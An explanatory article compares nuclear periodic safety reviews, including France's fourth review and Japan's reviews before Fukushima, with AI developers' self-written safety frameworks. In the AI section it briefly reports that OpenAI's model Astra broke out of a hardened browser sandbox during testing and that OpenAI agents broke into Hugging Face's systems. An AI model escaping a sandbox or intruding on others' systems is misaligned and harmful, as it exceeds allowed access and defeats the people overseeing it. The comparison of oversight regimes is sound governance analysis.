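# Periodic safety review in nuclear and financial regulation as a model for AI developers' safety frameworks

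## Scheduled review and the safety frameworks of AI developers

A scheduled review is a reassessment due on a date fixed in advance, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Nuclear and financial regulators rely heavily on such reviews. In most countries with nuclear power, reactor operators must reassess their plants against current standards about every ten years, in a process called periodic safety review (PSR). Large banks undergo regular stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession. They must also keep up-to-date plans for their own rescue or winding-up.

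The companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how the company will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will then do. They have mostly revised these frameworks when and how they chose, although new legal rules in California and the European Union now require a yearly review. Whether nuclear and banking reviews offer a model for AI depends on what is reviewed, who reviews it and what happens as a result, and regulators in both fields differ among themselves on all three.

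### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks have different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework, but much the same structure.

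Most AI developers' safety frameworks are built around conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, calls if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous, such as giving a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon. Developers use evaluations to test whether a model has that ability. The "then" is a set of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, and protecting its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). These frameworks also name the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

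METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a passage on updating the policy. These counts show only whether a document has a passage on each topic, not how firm the commitment is.

In 2026, OpenAI applied one of the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger the company tracks. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

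On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In one of the tests that followed, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient. It also said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

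The threshold led OpenAI to stop the work that fell short of its new controls, while the rest continued. Less than a month after the first alarm, OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient. Some of the delay came instead from a security incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Developers write and amend these documents themselves. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting a trust that has a role in its governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. The changes that Anthropic (2026) lists on its page of past versions range from a comprehensive rewrite to the amendment of a single footnote.

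Across the industry, amendments have tended to weaken the frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions from seven developers and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. These figures exclude 173 commitments that developers added, and language models did much of the coding, with Zhu as the only human judge.

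AI developers, rather than legislators, still draft the safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that California, New York and the European Union built their rules on the companies' documents. California's statute requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework.

### Four ways of looking again

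Scheduled review happens at set times, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. For example, a law might require every bus to pass a roadworthiness test once a year, however well it has been running.

Suppose the law also requires any bus that has been in a collision to be examined before it carries passengers again. This is event-triggered review, in which a rule names an event beforehand and the bus is examined sooner than scheduled if that event occurs. The company keeps a maintenance manual, and the manager may make an ad hoc revision to it at any time and for any reason. The transport authority might also give an inspector a pass to the depot, with the right to open any engine cover and ask for any record. This is supervision, in which officials have continuing access and choose what to examine and demand.

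These arrangements miss different things. A yearly test is good at finding rust, which builds up without any event to mark it, but a test passed in March doesn't help with a brake line that fails in April. An event trigger works only if the people who wrote the rule foresaw the event and somebody reports it. The manager who rewrites the manual may know the buses better than any tester does, but may also be trying to save money. Supervision is continuous, but the inspector has to decide where to look, and after a quiet year it can be hard to tell whether the buses are sound or the inspector hasn't looked closely enough.

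Some AI developers have combined scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by gains in capability. Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. Naver, a South Korean internet company, once aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Zhu records this clause, but the current version of Naver's framework no longer contains it.

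Event triggers and ad hoc revisions are easy to confuse because events prompt both. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change its Preparedness Framework, citing both the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. That expectation was weaker than a trigger, which would have obliged the company to complete a review before continuing.

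### What a review can examine

A tester who checks a bus's brakes is examining the hazardous object. An auditor who compares the workshop's records with the maintenance manual is examining whether the organisation follows its own rules. An engineer who asks whether the manual's brake-change interval is short enough for steep routes is examining whether those rules are adequate. A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. A workshop can follow a bad manual exactly, and a company that ignores a good manual may still run sound buses for a while.

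Anthropic's policy provides for regular risk reports on its models. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Changes to the policy's rules go through the board.

An episode from 2024 shows why it helps to assess compliance and adequacy separately. Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed. It disclosed the lapse and lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. The new rule may well have been better, but the organisation that missed the deadline also changed it, and reviewers checking only compliance the following year would have found nothing wrong.

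Outside researchers have also tried to judge whether the frameworks are adequate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The best framework scored 34%, the worst 8% and the median 18%. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a low score is not evidence that a company's models are dangerous or that its staff are careless. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

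The regimes in the coming sections concentrate on different objects.

| Regime | What the review mainly examines |
|---|---|
| Periodic safety review of nuclear plants, including Japan's before the Fukushima accident | The hazardous object: the reactor |
| United States reactor regulation, which has no ten-yearly review | Compliance: whether the plant keeps to its licensing basis, the requirements and safety documents on which its permission to operate rests |
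| Stress tests of banks and of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The hazardous object: the balance sheet |
| Recovery plans (for a bank in trouble) and resolution plans (for a bank that has failed) | Adequacy of the rules: the bank's own plan |
| AI developers' evaluations and risk reports | The hazardous object: the model |
| Compliance reviews that AI developers conduct or commission | Compliance: whether the developer followed its framework |
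| Yearly framework reviews under the new AI laws | Adequacy of the rules: the framework |

Reviewing a plant or firm overlaps somewhat with reviewing the rules it must follow, especially in the nuclear case. A periodic safety review (PSR) compares an old plant with current standards, so it can show that the plant's licensing basis is itself out of date.

The table also shows a problem with copying the ten-yearly review directly, since the yearly review in the AI laws covers a document, while a PSR covers a nuclear plant. Within AI, the closest equivalent to a PSR is a developer's report on its models. The closest equivalent to a framework review is in banking, where a recovery plan is also a document in which a firm states what it will do once a certain threshold is reached.

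### The questions for every case

Seven questions make such different regimes comparable. OpenAI's framework, as it applied to Astra, gives one set of answers.

1. Who reviews? OpenAI's staff run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, assesses the results. Outside experts take part if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it.
2. Against what standard? The thresholds are OpenAI's own. A bus tester applies a standard that the bus company cannot edit.
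3. Who fixes the scope? This matters because a diligent reviewer can still miss a danger that lies outside the terms of the review. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model at all.
4. How often? OpenAI tests before each release that the framework covers, so the pace of its products sets the pace of review.
5. Who decides? The people who review often have power only to recommend. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework makes no provision for sign-off, a regulator's formal decision that a review is adequate, with power to act if it is not.
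6. What follows a bad result? For a Critical model the listed answer is a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The company may, however, lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must then say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.
7. What does the public see? OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for major releases, with redactions where it considers them necessary.

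Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause in development, and often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

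## The ten-yearly safety review of nuclear power plants

The operator of a nuclear plant carries out its own periodic safety review (PSR), but first agrees with the regulator what the review will cover and which standards it will apply. Afterwards, the regulator assesses the findings and the plan for improvements, and decides whether the plant's licensing basis is still valid.

The standard description of the procedure is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a guide known as SSG-25. It was published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes international standards for nuclear safety. The guide presents the periodic safety review as an addition to routine reviews of operation and special reviews after major events, which the IAEA calls "the primary means of ensuring safety".

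Those other checks usually deal with one change or one incident at a time. If engineers connect new equipment to a plant's emergency power supply over ten years, each addition may be small enough to approve, yet the total may be more than the supply can carry. A PSR is meant to catch such cumulative effects, along with ageing and changes in safety standards. Routine reviews typically miss these, according to *DS535*, a page by the German reactor safety organisation GRS about the guide's revision.

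### The guides and the law

The IAEA published its first guide to these reviews in 1994. Its successor, the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (2003), had 52 pages, and the later SSG-25 has 106. SSG-25 is itself being revised. The IAEA's *Periodic safety review for nuclear power plants (Revision of SSG-25)* (2022) contains comments that governments made on the plan for the revision in April 2022. The draft, DS535, is also titled *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. The IAEA asked its member states for comments on it in 2025, and Australia's consultation, ARPANSA's *IAEA Draft Safety Guide* (2025), closed on 1 November.

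In March 2026 the IAEA was still working through the comments, so it had not yet adopted the draft. The guide to ten-yearly reviews has therefore not been revised for more than ten years. Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, reports an agreement to review the IAEA's safety standards every five years.

IAEA guides are recommendations, and the legal duty to review comes from treaties and national law. Article 14 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in 1996, requires comprehensive and systematic safety assessments throughout a plant's life but does not set an interval. In the 2015 Vienna Declaration, the parties added that these assessments should be periodic and regular, and that operators should make reasonably practicable improvements in good time.

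The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on peer review rather than penalties. Each country reports on its own safety measures and answers questions from the others. Before the meeting of April 2026, the parties asked one another 5,481 written questions, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026). Thirteen of the 98 parties submitted no report, though none of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant.

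European Union Directive 2014/87/Euratom requires operators to reassess the safety of each nuclear installation at least every ten years, under the regulator's control. They must check that the installation complies with its current design basis and look for further safety improvements, taking account of ageing, operating experience, new research and developments in international standards.

### Why ten years

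In SSG-25, the IAEA justifies the interval by listing eight changes likely to occur at or around a plant within a decade. Standards, scientific knowledge and methods of analysis develop, plant modifications accumulate, equipment ages, and operating experience grows. The operator may start to run the plant differently, and housing or industry may be built nearby. Experienced staff leave, and management structures change.

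The draft revision adds two more reasons: the lessons of major events at other nuclear or industrial sites, and the fact that hazards change over time and new assessments of them become available.

This argument from experience doesn't show that ten years is better than eight or twelve. The IAEA calls the interval "reasonable" in light of international practice. It argues against a longer one because operators would discover important problems later, and the people who had worked on the previous review would have moved on, taking their knowledge with them. A much shorter interval would be difficult in practice because the review can take years and the resulting building work even longer.

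In the draft, the IAEA also warns against basing the review interval on the refuelling cycle. Some new designs may run much longer between refuellings, or allow the operator to replace a whole reactor module, but the interval should still depend on how quickly the listed conditions change.

A PSR should take no more than three years, from when the operator and regulator agree on its terms to when they settle the final plan for improvements. The limit does not include the time needed to carry out that plan. Reviews after a plant's first are usually quicker because they can concentrate on what has changed, although the reviewers must still check whether the previous PSR's conclusions hold.

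### Agreeing the terms in advance

The operator writes a basis document and submits it to the regulator for approval. The document sets out the scope of the review, the method, the timetable and the standards that apply. It also defines how the reviewers will rank and resolve any problems they find, so the operator can't choose a more lenient scale after seeing the results.

The basis document sets a cut-off date, and the reviewers disregard new standards and information that appear after it. Several teams usually review different parts of the plant in parallel, and nobody could combine their conclusions if they used different editions of the same standard. The date also lets the reviewers finish, since new studies keep appearing.

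An important discovery made just after the cut-off date might wait ten years for the next PSR. To limit this risk, the IAEA says the operator should act at once and tell the regulator, without waiting for the review to end, if it finds an immediate and significant risk to workers, the public or the environment, or finds that the plant may be breaching its licensing basis. The PSR has no similar provision for new evidence that is worrying but not urgent, which has to reach the regulator through routine oversight or a special review.

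A review may leave out some subjects from the start. SSG-25 generally excludes physical security because the details are confidential, and leaves it to separate reviews by national authorities. The draft calls for reviewers to examine at least the points where security and safety interact. For example, a locked door that keeps out an intruder may also delay a technician who needs to reach a valve.

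### The fourteen safety factors

The IAEA divides the review into fourteen subjects, which it calls safety factors, and sorts them into five groups. A country may divide the review differently as long as it still covers everything important to safety.

| Group | Safety factors | What reviewers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Design; actual condition of structures, systems and components; equipment qualification; ageing | Does the plant meet current standards, and will its equipment work when needed until the next review? |
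| Safety analysis | Deterministic safety analysis; probabilistic safety assessment; hazard analysis | Would the plant withstand specified accidents, how likely are dangerous chains of failures, and what could fires, floods or earthquakes do? |
| Performance and experience | Safety performance; feedback of operating experience | What do the plant's own record and events elsewhere reveal? |
| Management | Organisation, management system and safety culture; operational limits and procedures; human factors; emergency planning | Can the people and procedures keep the plant safe, and cope if something goes wrong? |
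| Environment | Radiological impact on the environment | Does the operator measure and control what the plant releases? |

Reviewers compare the plant's design with current national and international requirements, clause by clause, and note where it departs from them. They assess the plant's actual condition through inspections, maintenance records and walks through the plant. The IAEA reports that the first periodic safety review at an older plant may reveal differences between the design documents and the plant itself. These differences matter because engineers base their later safety calculations on the documents.

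Operators can do most of the review with their own staff, who know the plant best. But four of the fourteen factors concern management, and employees may find it hard to judge their own organisation. The IAEA suggests that specialists completely independent of the operator could do better on safety culture and human factors. Hiring them doesn't reduce the operator's responsibility for the review. The agency also offers to check a government's whole PSR programme against IAEA standards.

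### From findings to a decision

Reviewers record a positive finding where practice at the plant matches good practice under current standards. They record a negative finding, or deviation, where the plant falls short of current standards or industry practice, departs from its licensing basis, or doesn't match its own documents.

The operator then sorts the negative findings into three groups. Some call for an improvement. Others are too minor to need one, so the operator records its reasons and closes the matter. The rest may have no practicable remedy, and the operator should check after a suitable period whether one has become available. In every case, the operator has to justify its choice and seek the regulator's agreement.

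In the global assessment that follows, a team from several disciplines considers all the findings together. Some of the team's members should have had no part in the earlier reviews. Deviations that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in combination, and a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. For example, if a plant lacks automatic protection against a rare fault that develops slowly, well-trained operators with a good procedure may have time to deal with it. The IAEA allows the team to use estimates of probability, but advises against basing the decision on them alone.

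The operator puts the improvements into a single plan that gives dates and the money and staff needed. The operator should complete most of the improvements well before the next PSR.

The regulator reviews the findings and the plan, and may run its own calculations with different computer codes. It can ask for further improvements. The operator and regulator then agree on a revised plan, and the regulator takes whatever licensing action the law provides for. Afterwards, the operator must report completed improvements and significant delays.

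That licensing action varies between countries. *Periodic Safety Review process for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), by the European nuclear regulators' association WENRA, describes the PSR as a self-assessment by the operator, which the regulator independently verifies. In some countries the result feeds into a formal decision, such as the renewal of a licence. In others the regulator examines it as part of ordinary oversight and makes no separate decision.

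The IAEA recommends publishing a summary of each review. WENRA accepts public participation in a regulator's licensing decisions, but most of its members don't invite the public into the review itself. They argue that public involvement could change the nature of the review and blur the operator's responsibility for it.

### Old plants and current standards

A periodic safety review applies today's standards, so almost any reactor from around 1980 will fall short somewhere. Many plants would have to close if they all had to meet every new standard in full, but there would be little to review if old plants only had to meet old standards.

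The IAEA treats two kinds of shortfall differently. The operator must correct any breach of the plant's licensing basis, but if the plant complies with that basis and falls short only of newer standards, the operator should make the improvements that are "reasonably practicable". The draft revision separates the two responses more clearly than SSG-25 does, calling the first corrective actions and the second safety improvements.

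In British safety law, a measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under such a test, an operator might have to install another pump but wouldn't have to rebuild the plant around a new containment, the thick structure that encloses the reactor.

The operator pays for the improvements and also makes the first judgement about whether they are practicable, which gives it a reason to find that they aren't. The regulator therefore needs the power to disagree. The meaning of "current" is also partly negotiable. In a footnote to the draft, the IAEA defines it as the latest revision applicable to the plant, given the national rules and the licensing basis as agreed between operator and regulator, so two countries could hold identical reactors to different standards.

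### France's fourth review

Électricité de France (EDF) runs 32 reactors of 900 megawatts, the oldest operating in France. They entered service between 1977 and 1987. French reactor licences have no expiry date, but a 2006 act requires a review every ten years, after which the regulator sets the conditions for the next ten. The regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) until 2025, when a merged body, ASNR, took over.

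The fourth review was especially important because the designers had assumed a service life of 40 years, as ASN (2021) explained when it announced its decision. For this review, EDF proposed the ambitious standard of moving the old reactors towards the safety objectives of the EPR, a much newer design.

EDF and ASN split the review into two phases because all 32 reactors have a similar design. They studied the common questions once, in a generic phase, and then reviewed each reactor and its site.

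| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | EDF proposes the objectives and themes of the generic phase |
| April 2016 | ASN gives its position on them and adds demands |
| September 2018 | EDF sets out the measures it intends to take |
| September 2018 to March 2019 | Public consultation |
| June to December 2019 | Tricastin 1 is the first reactor to undergo its fourth ten-yearly outage |
| February 2021 | ASN closes the generic phase and sets requirements for all 32 reactors |
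| 2023 | Tricastin 1 becomes the first reactor licensed to run beyond 40 years |
| December 2023 | ASN changes some of the deadlines at EDF's request |
| End of 2025 | 25 of the 32 reactors have completed the outage |
| 2031 | Scheduled date of the last reactor's review |
| 2036 | Last deadlines for improvements |

Most of these dates come from EDF's *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026), a progress report that ASN requires the company to publish every year. The schedule to 2031 comes from ASN's *Nuclear Power Plants Going Beyond 40 Years* (2021). EDF reports that 25 reactors have completed the outage, whereas ASNR writes "started or completed".

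EDF's 2013 proposal and ASN's 2016 reply served much the same purpose as a basis document. Before replying, ASN consulted its technical support institute, its standing committees of experts and the public. The later consultation on EDF's measures included sixteen public meetings with 1,300 attendees and received about 1,600 contributions. ASN also published its draft decision for comment, then made some deadlines for studies earlier and postponed other deadlines.

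The generic phase took almost seven and a half years, longer than the five to six that EDF describes as normal. Even counted from ASN's reply in 2016, it took nearly five years, well over the IAEA's three-year limit for an entire PSR. That comparison is a little unfair, since the phase covered 32 reactors and a large programme of new studies. But the delay also means that reactors are reviewed against older objectives. Those that ASN settled in 2016 will still shape the review of Chinon B4, which ASN has scheduled for 2031.

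In the second phase EDF shuts each reactor down for about six months. Its staff test the main cooling circuit at 206 times atmospheric pressure, check that the containment doesn't leak, correct faults and install most of the improvements. EDF then sends ASN a concluding report. A public inquiry follows, and ASN rules on each reactor individually.

The improvements include a new system of pumps, heat exchangers and pipes that would remove heat from the containment if the reactor core melted, without venting radioactive gas to relieve the pressure. EDF's contractors had installed it at 25 reactors by the end of 2025. Other improvements add a backup water supply for the steam generators, extra cooling for the pools that hold spent fuel, and protection against tornadoes.

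EDF does not have to modify a plant for every weakness it studies. At the four Bugey reactors, it had to identify the rooms most sensitive to the loss of fixed fire sprinklers. It did so in 2025, concluded that the existing precautions were sufficient, and proposed no further modification.

The regulator's requirements set 105 deadlines for 2025 alone, 30 for modifications to the plants and 75 for documents, studies or tests. EDF reports that it met them all. In October 2020 the company estimated that its entire refurbishment programme, the Grand Carénage, would cost €49.4 billion from 2014 to 2025. The fourth review accounts for only part of that sum, because the programme covers all EDF's reactors and includes much ordinary maintenance.

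ASN allowed EDF to spread the work out so that contractors could meet the required quality and operators could train on the new equipment. Most improvements had to be in place before the concluding report, and the rest within five years of it, or six for the first seven reactors.

In October 2023 EDF asked for changes so that it could group the work into fewer packages and protect itself against shifts in its outage schedule. It had also had trouble drilling wells for emergency water at some sites. ASN agreed two months later. EDF's current schedule allows eight years for certain modifications at Tricastin 1 and Bugey 2. The last of the work at Tricastin 1 is due in 2028, about two years before the next review.

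### Benefits and complaints

The best evidence that PSRs improve safety is the equipment they lead operators to install. In its report on 2025, ASNR concludes that the modifications are "significantly improving the safety" of the 900-megawatt and 1,300-megawatt reactors. It says that France can now aim for the same safety objectives at these plants as at third-generation reactors. ASNR helped to design the programme it is judging, but the pumps and cooling systems are in place, and many would help in an accident that the original designers had not provided for.

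It is much harder to measure how many accidents the reviews have prevented. Comparing countries with and without PSRs cannot settle the question, because severe accidents are too rare and the countries differ in many other ways.

It is also unclear how much of the French improvement came from the ten-yearly schedule. In 2012, the Fukushima accident led ASN to order a "hardened safety core" of equipment able to survive extreme events. The scheduled fourth review then provided the outages, engineering studies and deadlines for installing much of it. Without the accident, ASN might well have required less in that review.

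The part of the review that checks whether reactors comply with existing rules has found fewer unexpected problems. EDF analysed the results from the reactors that had finished by the end of 2021 and found no form of deterioration that its maintenance programmes had missed, and no fault common to the series that required faster checks. This may reflect good maintenance, though it is EDF's own assessment. Most of the visible gain in France has come from comparing old plants with newer standards.

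Critics complain that decisions come late. *Enjeux du 4ème réexamen périodique de sûreté des réacteurs 900 MWe* (2019), a report by WISE-Paris, a consultancy critical of French nuclear policy, charts reactors that kept running after their third ten-yearly outage before the regulator, ASN, had ruled on them. This happened again in the fourth review. Tricastin 1 restarted on 19 December 2019, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2020*, over a year before ASN closed the generic phase. Nuclear Engineering International dates the reactor's licence to run beyond 40 years to 2023, some 43 years after it first started up.

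This was lawful because French licences don't expire, and EDF had already made most of the improvements during the outage. Even so, the reactor didn't need the formal decision before it could restart.

The order was better for the 1,300-megawatt reactors, although their generic phase took eight years. ASNR closed that phase on 1 July 2025, six months before the first outage began at Paluel 1.

EDF complains that the fourth PSR is a greater burden on its staff and sites than anything since it built the fleet, even though the IAEA expects later PSRs to need less effort than the first. EDF expects to prepare about thirty sets of changes to the reactors' operating rules, each of which needs the regulator's authorisation. Plant staff then have to work out which version applies to which reactor, and EDF says this has made the rules much more complicated to use.

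Installing so much equipment can also introduce faults. In 2024 EDF found defects in the supports for new cable trays at two Blayais reactors. The trays were part of the hardened safety core, so their supports had to withstand an extreme earthquake. EDF calculated that the defective supports would survive the smaller earthquake that the reactors already had to withstand, and began repairing them to the higher standard.

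The IAEA acknowledges that periodic safety reviews can create a large programme of simultaneous work. It accepts alternatives partly because countries that deal with safety issues as they arise, as the United States does, can avoid this.

Ten years has also proved too short a horizon for some decisions. To plan new power stations, a country has to know well in advance how long the old ones can safely run. According to *Préparation à une poursuite de fonctionnement des CNPE au-delà de 50 ans* (2026), a presentation on running French reactors beyond 50 years, energy policy can't take account of safety questions early enough if they are reviewed only every ten years. ASNR is therefore examining operation to 60 years and beyond in a separate exercise, alongside the PSRs. It aims to give energy planners at least fifteen years' notice and planned to deliver its opinion at the end of 2026.

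## Japan's periodic reviews before the Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's Pacific coast sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The water disabled the cooling pumps and most of the emergency power supply. Staff could not keep the reactors cool, and three of the six suffered severe core damage. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The law required the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to carry out periodic safety reviews. TEPCO had calculated three years before the accident, outside those reviews, that a tsunami could flood the site.

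### What the reviews covered

Japanese operators began periodic safety reviews voluntarily in 1992, and a ministerial ordinance made them compulsory in 2003. By 2007 every reactor more than ten years old had reportedly been through at least one. But the rules did not require operators to re-examine external hazards such as earthquakes and floods, as the Director General's report in the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) explains. The reviews also left out plant design. In 2010 Japan told the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that its plants had sufficient safety margins, so it had no system for bringing them up to newer standards.

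In 2003, after a scandal in which TEPCO had falsified inspection records, Japan made the reviews compulsory but reduced outside scrutiny of them. Until then, government officials had assessed the operators' review reports. Afterwards the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), treated the reviews as self-assessments. It stopped receiving the operators' analyses of accident probabilities and stopped evaluating the reports, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), a chapter of the final report by the government's investigation committee. NISA's inspectors still confirmed that each operator had carried out its review. In 2007 a visiting IAEA team suggested that operators report all their conclusions to NISA, but the government had not required this by the time of the accident.

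The ten-year timetable also gave officials a reason to wait. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired a government committee on nuclear safety goals, told the investigators that the first round of reviews had estimated only the risk of accidents that started inside the plant. He had intended to add external events in the second round, ten years later. Kondo accepted that the methods for estimating earthquake risk had already been good enough to use. His committee had discussed earthquakes, fires and volcanoes, but not tsunamis.

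A separate ageing review was due when a reactor reached 30 years and every ten years after that. It covered the condition of selected components. NISA approved the 40-year review of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 on 7 February 2011, clearing the reactor to run for another ten years.

NISA could not have ordered improvements even if a review had produced a worrying result. Reactor permits had no expiry date, and the agency had no legal basis for ordering a "backfit", which means applying current requirements to an existing plant. It could only ask operators for a "back-check" when standards or knowledge changed.

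### The estimates and the wave

TEPCO did not reassess the tsunami hazard between 1966 and 2002. The later estimates, set out in the IAEA's technical volume on safety assessment, all exceeded the original one. The seawater pumps stood on ground 4 metres above the plant's reference sea level, the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres.

| Date | Tsunami height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
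|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The 1960 Chilean tsunami, as recorded at a port 50 km away | Used this height in the original design |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised the pumps |
| 2008 | Up to 9.3 m at the pumps of Units 1 to 4, and 15.7 m at the southern edge of the site | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | Sought further study |
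| 2008–2009 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Trial calculation based on a tsunami in the year 869 | Sought further study |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The society's method with newer seabed and tide data | Raised the pumps |
| 11 March 2011 | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m | The actual tsunami | |

The gap between 6.1 and 15.7 metres came mainly from whether the calculation included a very large earthquake in the deep-sea trench off Fukushima. The civil engineers' method relied on historical earthquakes and left this source out because there was no record of one that large there. In July 2002, five months after the society published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO's 2008 calculation tested this possibility by modelling an 1896 earthquake from further north as if it had struck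 off the Fukushima coast.

The trial calculation showed water reaching the ground on which the reactor buildings stood. However, it assumed a far smaller earthquake than the one in 2011, and its estimate of the wave height at the pumps was almost four metres too low.

### Why the estimates did not lead to action

TEPCO's management considered the trial assumptions too uncertain to act on. No such earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, and the whole industry used the civil engineers' method. The government's disaster council had also left this kind of earthquake out of its plans. In 2009 TEPCO and other utilities asked the civil engineers to review the assumptions, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up an internal working group on tsunami protection. Both efforts were still under way in March 2011.

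Meanwhile TEPCO took no interim measures against the higher estimates, such as protecting the emergency generators from flooding, and NISA did not ask for any. TEPCO already had evidence that the generators were vulnerable, because in 1991 a corroded pipe had leaked water into the room that held Unit 1's emergency power system.

The accepted estimates also had little effect on the regulator. TEPCO never formally submitted its 2002 results to NISA, which knew of them but neither approved nor rejected them. The plant's licensing basis therefore still assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres when the accident happened, and an inspector who checked the plant only against that basis would have had no reason to object.

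In 2006 NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against new seismic guidelines, a process called a back-check, but the guidelines covered tsunamis only briefly and in general terms. By the end of 2010 NISA had received reports on three of the plant's reactors, none of which included a tsunami evaluation. TEPCO planned to finish the tsunami evaluation by 2016.

The government's investigators found that on 3 March 2011 TEPCO asked officials to change the wording of a draft earthquake assessment because it read as though earthquakes like the one in 869 were frequent. Four days later the company told NISA that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could hit the plant, according to the campaign group Greenpeace in *후쿠시마의 교훈* ("Lessons from Fukushima").

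### Where the fault lay

Scientific disagreement is part of the explanation. Seismologists told the government's investigators that they had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench. Many believed that earthquakes that large occurred only where the colliding plates were relatively young, as in Chile. Seismologists also disagreed about whether a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could strike off Fukushima. The disaster council left out such an earthquake partly because including it would have created a legal duty to prepare for it, and officials wanted firmer evidence before imposing that duty.

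This is a reasonable defence of the failure to predict the 2011 earthquake, but a weaker one of the decision to wait. Seismologists used a historical record of about four centuries for this stretch of coast, while nuclear safety assessments typically cover events expected once in about 10,000 years. Since the 1970s, engineers elsewhere had made up for short records by assuming an earthquake larger and closer than any in the local record, or by using evidence from similar regions. The IAEA concludes that either approach would have produced an estimated tsunami height close to TEPCO's trial result.

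The IAEA also blames the narrow scope of the periodic reviews. It argues that a more rigorous review would have given TEPCO and NISA a formal occasion to re-examine the hazard. That is plausible, but a review that covered tsunamis could still have settled on a height of 6.1 metres, because TEPCO and NISA both regarded the civil engineers' method as an adequate standard. The IAEA believes that international experts would have recommended better methods, but Japan had not asked them to review the site.

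The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) puts more weight on the relationship between the regulator and the industry. It describes the accident as "manmade" and the regulators as captured by the companies they oversaw. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but NISA left the matter to TEPCO. NISA also told operators that they did not need to consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

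Civil service rules moved NISA's staff to new jobs every two or three years, which made it harder to build expertise. NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, yet an IAEA team that visited in 2007 judged it "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy promotion agency. The IAEA later concluded that NISA had lacked the necessary independence in law, which suggests that outside reviewers can miss this kind of problem too.

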